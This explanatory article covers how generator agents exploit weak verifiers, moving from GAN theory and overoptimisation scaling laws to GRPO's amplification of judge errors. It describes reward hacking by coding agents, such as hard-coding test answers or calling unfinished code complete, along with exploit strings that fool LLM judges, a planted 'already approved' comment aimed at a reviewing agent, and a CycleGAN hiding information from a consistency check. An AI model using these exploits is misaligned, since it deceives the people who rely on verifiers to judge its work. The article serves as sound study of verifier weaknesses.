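# How generator agents exploit weak discriminators in adversarial pipelines

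## What are generator and discriminator agents?

A generator is a model that produces something, such as an image, an essay or a piece of code. A discriminator judges the result. The terms come from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for training image generators that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Developers now use the same terms for systems built from language models. In these systems, one agent (a language model that can act through tools, for instance by editing files) does the work, and another component decides whether that work earns a reward, beats the alternatives or goes into the product.

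The discriminator in such a system is a role that quite different things can fill. A verifier is a concrete check in that role, such as a test suite, a program that compares answers with a key, or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output). An LLM judge that can also use tools, for example to run the program under review, is a reviewing agent.

### The generative adversarial network

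A GAN consists of two neural networks that train together. The generator G takes a list of random numbers, z, and turns it into a sample G(z), for example a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator D takes a picture x and outputs one number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the real training data and not from G. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G to a team of counterfeiters and D to the police. Both networks train on a single quantity V, which D's updates raise and G's updates lower:

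$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

E stands for an average. The left-hand term averages log D(x) over real pictures. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so this term reaches its maximum of zero when D gives every real picture a probability of 1. The right-hand term averages log(1 − D(G(z))) over the generator's pictures, where 1 − D(G(z)) is the probability that D assigns to "fake". It also reaches its maximum of zero when D(G(z)) is 0 for every fake. Maximising V over D is therefore the ordinary training of a two-class classifier.

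G doesn't affect the left-hand term, so it can lower V only by producing pictures that D rates as probably real. If D scores a fake at 0.1, that fake contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1. If G changes so that D scores it at 0.9, the contribution drops to log 0.1, about −2.3.

Training alternates between the networks. D receives a batch of real pictures and a batch of fakes, and an update shifts its parameters towards telling them apart. Then a fresh batch of fakes goes through D, and an update shifts G's parameters. D is a differentiable function, so G gets much more than a verdict out of this. The gradient shows which small changes to each pixel would raise D's score, and backpropagation carries that information into G's weights. (There is a practical wrinkle. Early on, D rejects the crude fakes with near certainty and the right-hand term goes almost flat, which leaves G with little to learn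 from. Goodfellow and colleagues get round this by training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.)

Each network should improve the other as they train. For any fixed G, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the probabilities of picture x under the real data and under the generator. A picture three times as likely in the real data as in G's output scores 0.75. A well-trained D therefore reflects what G produces too rarely or too often, and G's updates use that information. As G's pictures approach the data, the crude differences disappear, and D can reduce its errors only by detecting subtler ones. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) suggests that D is in this sense closer to a teacher than to an adversary. At the end point of this process, G's distribution equals the data distribution and D outputs ½ for everything.

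The proof that training converges assumes networks with enough capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and updates made directly to the probability distribution. Real training adjusts network weights instead, so the convergence results do not apply to it, according to the tutorial. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that if G trains too long while D stays unchanged, G can collapse, mapping many different inputs z to the same output.

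### What carries over to language-model agents

The division of labour carries over, but most of the technical mechanisms do not. The generator still depends on the discriminator, because its output counts as successful whenever the discriminator accepts it.

One obstacle is that text is discrete. According to the tutorial, a GAN generator cannot have discrete outputs, because the gradient describes small continuous changes and no such change leads from one word to another. An LLM judge therefore cannot send a generator agent the pixel-by-pixel correction that D sends to G, but it can send a score or a written comment.

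In most agent pipelines, neither model changes during the run. For example, Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, describe a critic that reads each change proposed by Google's coding agent Jules, flags problems and returns the change for Jules to repair, several times if necessary. They note that this feedback affects Jules's next steps but not the models' learned parameters. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) extends the idea to plans that no human approves and reports 9.5% fewer task failures, although this figure is Google's own.

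Other developers refer to the GAN by name. An engineer at Anthropic based a generator-and-evaluator set-up on it. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp applies the idea to Claude Forge, an open-source project in which a reviewer with a fresh context window (the text a model has in view) writes comments to a feedback file for at most three rounds. The tutorial explains the pattern by comparing it to the way a GAN's two networks drive each other to improve. In Claude Forge, though, neither model learns anything, so the reviewer doesn't improve over the three rounds, even if the code does. The tutorial gives no measurements of the effect.

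The lack of correct examples matters at least as much. Half of what a GAN discriminator sees in training is real data, and it learns from those examples what real data looks like. A reviewing agent usually has no collection of correct solutions to its task. It has the task description, perhaps some tests, and whatever it learned in training about good code. Korevec and colleagues liken their critic to reference-free evaluation, which judges correctness without a reference implementation to compare against. A reviewing agent therefore has to judge whether the work is right, rather than whether it could have come from the real data. The GAN's end point, where an optimal discriminator finds no difference because none remains, does not carry over to this setting, because a reviewing agent that finds no fault may simply have missed one.

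One exception is *RLAC* (2025), which trains a generator and a critic against each other with a min-max objective much like a GAN's. For each output, the critic proposes one requirement that the output probably violates, such as a test case that a program will fail. An external validator checks the proposal, for instance by running the test. If the failure is real, the critic earns the reward; otherwise, the generator does. Like the real data in a GAN, the validator provides a reference that neither the generator nor the critic controls.

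### A date parser and its two verifiers

Suppose a team asks a coding agent for a function, `parse_date`, that turns text such as "4 March 2026" or "04/03/2026" into a calendar date. The specification puts the day before the month and requires an error for dates that do not exist.

The coding agent is the generator, and two verifiers share the discriminator's role. The first, a test suite, runs the function on a fixed list of strings and compares the results with the expected dates. If they match, the second verifier, a reviewing agent, reads the change (the new code, its comments and the coding agent's description of it) and approves or rejects it. Approved code goes into the shared codebase without a human reading it. The team could also measure how often the two verifiers err by keeping a ground truth check, such as a much longer list of dates that the coding agent never sees and that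 plays no part in the approval.

### Reward, selection and revision

A verdict on `parse_date` can act on the coding agent as a reward, as a filter, or as feedback for another attempt.

In reinforcement learning, the verdict serves as the reward. Versions of the function that pass earn a high reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make whatever produced them more likely, including on later tasks. The model being trained is usually called the policy. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters this way on 1,461 programming-contest problems. The reward comes from a leaky evaluator, plus a bonus for correct formatting. A strict evaluator serves as a ground truth check and is used only for auditing, not training.

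In selection, also called best-of-N, the generator writes several candidates and the verifier picks one, without any change to the weights. In *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier writes a critique of each candidate solution to a mathematics problem and then answers "True" or "False". It picks the candidate for which it gives "True" the highest probability. The verifier can only choose from the candidates it receives. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five recorded runs on each of 89 command-line tasks. All five runs passed the benchmark's own tests on 50 tasks and none passed on 3, so the verifier's choice mattered on the remaining 36.

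In revision, the generator reads the discriminator's verdict and writes a new draft. Zhang and colleagues write this as a draft y_t that depends on the problem, every earlier draft and the critique of each. The feedback can also be a score, as in *BAITBENCH* (2026), where an agent edits a machine-learning solution, runs a fixed evaluator, logs the attempt and edits again until its time runs out. What the agent learns stays in its context window, and unless someone saves it, the next task starts from the same model as before.

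The coupling is a property of the pipeline and reveals little about the verifier. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses one scoring method both to rank finished candidates and to supply rewards in training. The same mistake does more harm in some uses than in others. If the reviewing agent wrongly approves a flawed way of handling leap years, then under selection one bad function is accepted. Under revision the mistake can push successive drafts towards the flaw, and under reward it changes the model that will write all later functions.

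### False verdicts, reward hacking and prompt injection

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. Suppose `parse_date` treats every fourth year as a leap year and so accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. If the test suite contains no century years, the function passes. Korevec and colleagues give such errors as a reason to add a critic on top of tests, since a patch can match every expected case and still fail on unseen inputs.

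A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an example from contract review, where an automatic metric compared the passage an agent had extracted with the passage a human had marked. The metric rejected any extraction with less than 50% overlap in wording, so it rejected correct extractions that only left out boilerplate.

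A verifier's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts. Suppose the coding agent writes 100 versions of `parse_date`, 60 correct and 40 wrong. If the suite accepts 57 of the correct versions and 12 of the wrong ones, its TPR is 95%, its FPR is 30%, and about one in six accepted versions is wrong.

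Sun and colleagues trace both errors to the list of checks. The list is insufficient if a false claim can pass every check, and over-strict if a true claim can fail one. A list can have both faults at once, as in *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark used in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). Its coding tasks have tests that contradict the task description, so a correct solution fails and a solution can pass only by hacking or special-casing the tests.

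Reward hacking means scoring well under the verifier without doing the task the verifier was meant to check. A coding agent asked to write the date parser does this if it fills `parse_date` with a table of the test suite's strings and their expected answers.

A generator can exploit a discriminator without being trained, despite what the names suggest, if a loop keeps whichever of its outputs score best. Wahi ran a loop in which one language model rated codebases from 1 to 5 and another repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions. The loop kept the instructions that brought the ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then returned prose with no ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every codebase without reporting an error. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 happened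 to be closer to the reference average, so the loop kept the rewrite. This is one engineer's field report, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

A generator can also come to exploit a discriminator just by revising its output, at least with older models. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He et al., 2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite college application essays over five rounds, with a second copy of GPT-3.5 as the judge. The judge's scores climbed well above those of human annotators, who thought the last round had made the essays worse. Scores from another copy that saw each essay without the history stayed close to the human scores. The gap also shrank and was no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history, which suggests that shared context was a large part of the cause. The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Both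 models are long out of date, so the experiment is better evidence that this exploitation doesn't require weight updates than of how current models behave.

Prompt injection is text in the material a model processes that the model treats as an instruction. It is possible because many language-model systems process instructions and data together, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre explains. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) still ranks it first in the 2026 edition of its list of the main security risks in such systems, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. In the date parser, it could be a comment above the function claiming that a senior engineer has already signed off on the change and that the reviewer should approve it. The comment has no effect on the test suite, which only executes the code, but it is part of the text the reviewing agent has to judge.

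## Why does passing a weak discriminator say little about correctness?

In GAN theory, a generator that gets past the best possible discriminator has provably reproduced its data exactly. No real discriminator meets the conditions of the proof, and the guarantee weakens quickly when those conditions don't hold.

### What a perfect discriminator would guarantee

Goodfellow and colleagues first hold G fixed and look for the best D. Written out over all possible pictures, the quantity V is

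$$V(D,G) = \int \big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x)) \,\big]\, dx$$

If D can be any function, its value at one picture does not constrain its value at another, so the expression in brackets can reach its maximum separately at each x. Let a = p_data(x), b = p_g(x) and y = D(x). The slope of a·log y + b·log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which equals zero only at y = a/(a + b). The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this point is the maximum, which confirms the earlier formula for the optimal discriminator, D*.

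Putting D* back into V shows what G minimises when it faces this discriminator:

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\cdot \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero only when they are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they do not overlap. C(G) therefore ranges from 0, where D separates real from fake without error, down to −log 4 (about −1.39), where G's distribution equals the data distribution. Any difference between the two, however small, keeps C(G) above its minimum. G can't exploit this discriminator, because it can lower C(G) only by bringing its distribution closer to the data.

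The derivation assumes that D can be any function and that the averages cover unlimited real and generated pictures, but an actual discriminator has a fixed number of parameters and a finite training set.

### Discriminators of limited capacity

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out what remains of the guarantee when D has only w parameters. They measure the difference between two distributions μ and ν by the largest gap in average score that any discriminator in the class F of such networks can produce:

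$$d_F(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D \in F} \big|\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)] \,\big|$$

If this "neural net distance" is ε, no discriminator of that size can give real data and fakes average scores more than ε apart.

Suppose a generator outputs only m random examples from the real data, each equally often. Arora and colleagues prove that once m reaches roughly w/ε² (times a constant and some logarithmic factors), the distance between this list and the full distribution is almost certainly no more than ε. A generator that has memorised a finite list can therefore pass every discriminator of size w. The real distribution may be far more varied, since its number of distinct peaks can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

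As in opinion polling, a fixed discriminator's average score over m random examples is close to its average over all examples, and the error shrinks as m grows. This has to hold for every discriminator in the class at once, but a class with w parameters contains only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators, so a moderately larger m covers them all. Giving the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because its capacity limits it.

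For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, w/ε² is 100 million, before the constant and the logarithms. A generator limited to 100 million realistic faces might satisfy most users, and each face could be good, but the discriminator does not detect the lack of coverage. Arora and colleagues also show that, for any target distribution, a mixture of a limited number of generator networks can win against a discriminator of bounded size. Winning alone is therefore weak evidence that the generator has learned the target.

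These results show that such generators exist, but not that training will find one. However, Arora and colleagues cite a follow-up by Arora and Zhang that confirmed the lack of diversity in experiments. Some limited discriminators do better than others. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), a distance of exactly zero implies identical distributions if weighted sums of the discriminators in the class can approximate any bounded continuous function. That leaves open what a small non-zero distance means. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes examples where the neural net distance tracks the Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of difference, provided that some available generator can produce the data distribution exactly.

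If the test suite for `parse_date` contains 40 strings, its result depends only on the outputs for those 40 strings. Rerunning the suite adds no information, but adding strings does.

### A consistency check met with hidden information

A generator can also satisfy a check in a way its designers didn't foresee, even if the check looks hard to cheat. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN in which one generator turned aerial photographs into maps and another turned maps back into photographs. Two discriminators judged whether the outputs looked like real maps and real photographs. A further check, the cyclic consistency loss, compared each picture with the result of passing it through both generators. If the photograph came back intact, the map had presumably kept its content.

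An ordinary map doesn't contain enough detail to recover the original photograph, because photographs that differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree can correspond to the same map. Yet the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained signal in regions that looked empty.

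They then added noise to the maps to see what the reconstruction depended on. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 did nearly the maximum damage, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did much less. So the fine signal carried most of the information about the photograph, with very little in the visible map. The map generator had passed the consistency check without doing what the check was meant to enforce, and its maps still looked realistic.

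The generator that rebuilt the photographs changed too. Chu and colleagues found that an almost invisible alteration to nearly any map could make this generator produce a photograph of their choosing, and that the alteration needed shrank as training went on. They interpret this as cooperation between the two networks. A verifier that trains alongside a generator on a shared objective can thus become easier to satisfy, which defeats the purpose of an adversarial set-up. Gradients ran through both networks here, so the result doesn't transfer directly to language-model agents that exchange only text. It does show that a generator can end up with a hidden code without planning to deceive anyone.

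### How many accepted outputs are correct?

GAN theory compares whole distributions. A team with an agent pipeline usually needs to know something narrower, such as how likely a version of `parse_date` is to be correct once the verifier has accepted it. That probability depends on the generator as well as the verifier.

Let p be the generator's success rate, the share of its outputs that are correct before any check. Out of N outputs, pN are correct, and the verifier accepts p·TPR·N of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and it accepts (1 − p)·FPR·N of those. The share of accepted outputs that are correct, usually called the precision, is therefore

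$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

A verifier that accepts 95% of correct functions (its TPR) and 5% of wrong ones (its FPR) can still accept mostly wrong functions if the coding agent rarely succeeds. When the agent succeeds on 30% of 1,000 attempts, on average 285 of the 300 correct functions pass, along with 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 89% of the accepted functions are correct. On a task where the agent succeeds 1% of the time, the same verifier accepts on average 9.5 correct functions and 49.5 wrong ones per 1,000 attempts, so only about 16% of the accepted functions are correct.

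| Success rate p | Chance that one attempt passes | Share of accepted outputs that are correct | Chance that something passes within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 93% |
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 92% |

Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 19 here. Odds of 3 to 7 become 57 to 7, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 19 to 99.

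For hard tasks, this makes the FPR far more important than the TPR. At p = 0.01, a verifier that never rejected a correct answer would raise precision only from 16% to 17%. To bring precision back to 89%, the team would have to cut the FPR from 5% to about 0.12%.

The FPR is also not a property of the verifier alone. It is an average over the wrong outputs that a particular generator happens to produce, so a figure that one team measured on one model's mistakes may not hold for another model. (Random errors and repeatable ones also behave differently once a generator trains against them.)

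### Retrying until something passes

One way to deal with a low success rate is to let the agent retry until the verifier accepts. A single attempt passes with probability a = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, where p is the chance that the attempt is correct, and TPR and FPR are the verifier's true and false positive rates. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, which is about 95% for p = 0.01 and n = 50.

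Precision stays the same however many attempts the agent makes. The chance that attempt k is the first to pass and is also correct equals (1 − a)^(k−1)·p·TPR. Summing over n attempts gives (p·TPR/a)·(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ), and dividing by the chance of any pass leaves p·TPR/a, the precision for a single attempt. In the example, 50 tries raise the chance of ending up with a correct function from about 1% to 15%, and the chance of ending up with a wrong one from about 5% to 80%. The bottom row of the table shows the extreme case of an agent that never gets the task right but still has something accepted 92% of the time.

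Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger hidden test suites as the ground truth. Most models wrote at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval task and 50 to each MBPP task. Models whose first attempts were right less often also had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the original tests. For some models, even the accepted solutions were right less often than a single unchecked attempt from GPT-4o, and no number of retries can close that gap.

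The formula alone predicts some of this pattern, because a lower p reduces precision even at the same FPR. Stroebl and colleagues also suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile code. One solution to a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Poor tests on a subset of the tasks account for much of the effect, and the models are now old. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to newer models wherever the FPR stays above zero.

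In their results, a larger share of the accepted solutions was wrong as the number of attempts grew. This seems to contradict the constant precision, but it happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard ones. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.01, with the verifier from the table. After one attempt at each task, 78% of the accepted solutions are correct. After up to 50 attempts, only 53% are, although the precision on each kind of task hasn't changed.

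Retrying can therefore do net harm even if we ignore the computation it uses. If a wrong solution does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting a solution is worthwhile only when the precision exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 4 the threshold is 80%, which only the easy tasks in this illustration exceed. In the HumanEval experiments with c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. At high enough values of c, it was zero. The share of wrong solutions rose steeply with more attempts for some models and only gradually for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

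Their set-up assumes no false negatives and relies on tests that people wrote. The ceiling does not apply to a verifier with a false positive rate of zero. They give proof checkers as an example because a proof that passes is correct, so more attempts do help.

### When the generator moves towards the errors

All of this arithmetic holds the generator fixed. Retrying changes which outputs leave the pipeline, but each attempt comes from the same distribution as the one before. Optimisation changes the distribution, because reinforcement learning also makes the wrong outputs that the verifier happened to accept more likely. (How training comes to reinforce one particular exploit is a separate matter.)

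In the formula, p may rise during training, but the FPR can rise too, because a growing share of the generator's mistakes pass the verifier. If p stays at 0.3 while the FPR on the generator's current output climbs from 5% to 50%, precision falls from 89% to 45%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. An error rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date afterwards.

Best-of-n selection lies somewhere between the two. Like retrying, it leaves the generator unchanged. But a pass/fail verifier applies the same threshold to every attempt, whereas best-of-n selects the highest score. Among 1,000 candidates, that score is extreme, and it can come from a large scoring error as well as from exceptional quality.

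### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their verifiers were reward models, language models trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed.

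They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the optimised policy has moved from the initial one. For best-of-n it depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

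The values of α and β differ between the two methods. The gold score climbs quickly at first when α is large and turns down early when β is large. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), returns to its starting level at d = α/β and then falls below it. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps climbing well after the gold score has turned down. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, so the curve's fit beyond n = 1,000 was a prediction.

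Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline in the gold score comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Plain noise can't explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Picking answers with a high proxy score then raises the gold score by a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the proxy score's gain, or half if the variances are equal. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

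Larger proxies and more labels reduced the problem, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy sooner, though a comparison of only two sizes is limited evidence. Penalizing movement away from the initial policy worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

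The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used GPT-3 models, and its ground truth was another reward model, so it left out any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could, a caveat that matters more now than it did in 2022.

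*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula still fitted, with GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of the gold score. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the overoptimisation, although an LLM judge is an imperfect ground truth.

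Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Their model treats the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of n such draws lies, on average, about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The gain is capped by the lower of two limits. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of those, and a KL divergence of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers.

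The experiments measured how the peak gold gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while proportionality to M explained only 57%. Proportionality to log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't establish the exact form. In either case, the gain grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%. Teams should let K grow only with the logarithm of M, because optimising harder than the data supports risks overoptimisation. The experiments used best-of-n and an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning, with no policy training and no human labels.

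### When can a reward be hacked?

The curves describe what happened to particular proxies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, tried to establish when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

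$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. If no pair of policies allows this, the rewards are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because one more rewarded room always makes up for the loss of the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which has twice the true reward.

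Even the harmless proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else with one that cleans the attic one time in ten and otherwise does nothing. The proxy gives them 0 and 0.1, but their true values are 1 and 0.1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all the randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Restricting the set to policies that score almost perfectly under the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help. But for a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists as long as the policies differ in what they do.

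The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions and a reward that depends only on the current ones. A language model generates text by random sampling, and training adjusts its probabilities in small steps, so the negative result probably fits better. By this standard, nearly every test suite is hackable. A `parse_date` that only looks up the tested dates in a table scores perfectly, while a function whose only error is on a tested date scores lower.

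But this standard is very strict, because a proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no training run would ever reach them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and they cite experiments by Alexander Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimising a hand-built proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

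Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. On the best-of-n curve, the definition of Skalse and colleagues makes the proxy hackable if the gold score dips at all after its peak, at d = α/(2β). Under the less strict definition, the proxy is hackable only if the gold score ends below its starting point, which happens beyond d = α/β, twice as far out.

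## How does a generator in training find a loophole?

A hackable reward leads to hacking only if the policy finds an exploit during training. Unlike a GAN's generator, the policy gets no gradient from its verifier, so it has to write an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. Whether the policy then uses the exploit more often depends on how the training method turns scores into updates.

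### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training method. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, says that most open reasoning models rely on this kind of training.

At each step, the policy receives a batch of prompts and writes a group of answers to each one, for example eight. The verifier gives answer i a reward r_i of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

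$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here r̄ is the group's mean reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A_i is the answer's advantage. The update makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. The updated policy then generates the next batch.

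Suppose seven of the eight answers to a hard prompt are honest attempts that fail. The eighth contains only the words "Thought process:", and the LLM judge wrongly accepts it. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 and each honest attempt gets about −0.35. The update therefore strongly reinforces the exploit and mildly discourages trying to solve the problem.

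On an easier prompt, the judge might accept six of the eight answers, including the same exploit. The mean is then 0.75 and the exploit's advantage only about 0.5. If the judge accepts all eight answers or none of them, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. For a group of eight in which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer receives

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

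This design is useful because a correct answer that is alone in its group also gets 2.5, so the policy learns a lot from a rare success on a hard problem. But the formula uses only the verifier's verdicts, not whether the answers are actually correct, and Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### From one lucky answer to a habit

A single update barely changes the policy, so an exploit has to earn reward repeatedly before it spreads. A pattern's propensity is the share of the policy's answers that show it before training. Its exposure is its propensity multiplied by the verifier's false positive rate on that pattern, which gives the rate at which the exploit earns reward.

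Suppose the team behind `parse_date` trains its coding agent against the reviewing agent, with 256 answers per step. In 2% of its answers, the agent leaves the function unfinished but describes it as complete, and the reviewer accepts 60% of these. In another 0.3%, the function returns today's date whenever it can't read the input, and the reviewer accepts 90% of those. At each step, the agent is rewarded about 3 times for unfinished functions (256 × 0.02 × 0.6) and about 0.7 times for functions that return today's date (256 × 0.003 × 0.9). Someone who tested only the reviewer would worry most about the today's-date functions because the reviewer accepts them at a higher rate, but the agent is rewarded more than four times as often for unfinished ones.

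### Predicting the first exploit

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a policy adopts first. The experiments used mathematics problems with whole-number answers and LLM judges that compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. The 14 exploit patterns contained no real mathematical work. They included a lone "{", the opener "Thought process:", random characters, a bare claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system message.

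Lyu and colleagues measured a judge's FPR on each pattern by submitting a typical string as the answer to 471 problems and counting how often the judge accepted it. Propensity was harder to study because they found only 19 such answers among 174,760 from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

They therefore planted the exploits before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by exploit strings. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the doses, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. These doses were unrelated to the judges' FPRs, so the researchers could separate the two factors. Lyu and colleagues then sampled 4,000 answers from each version on each set of problems, measured the propensities and recorded the exposure scores before reinforcement learning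 began.

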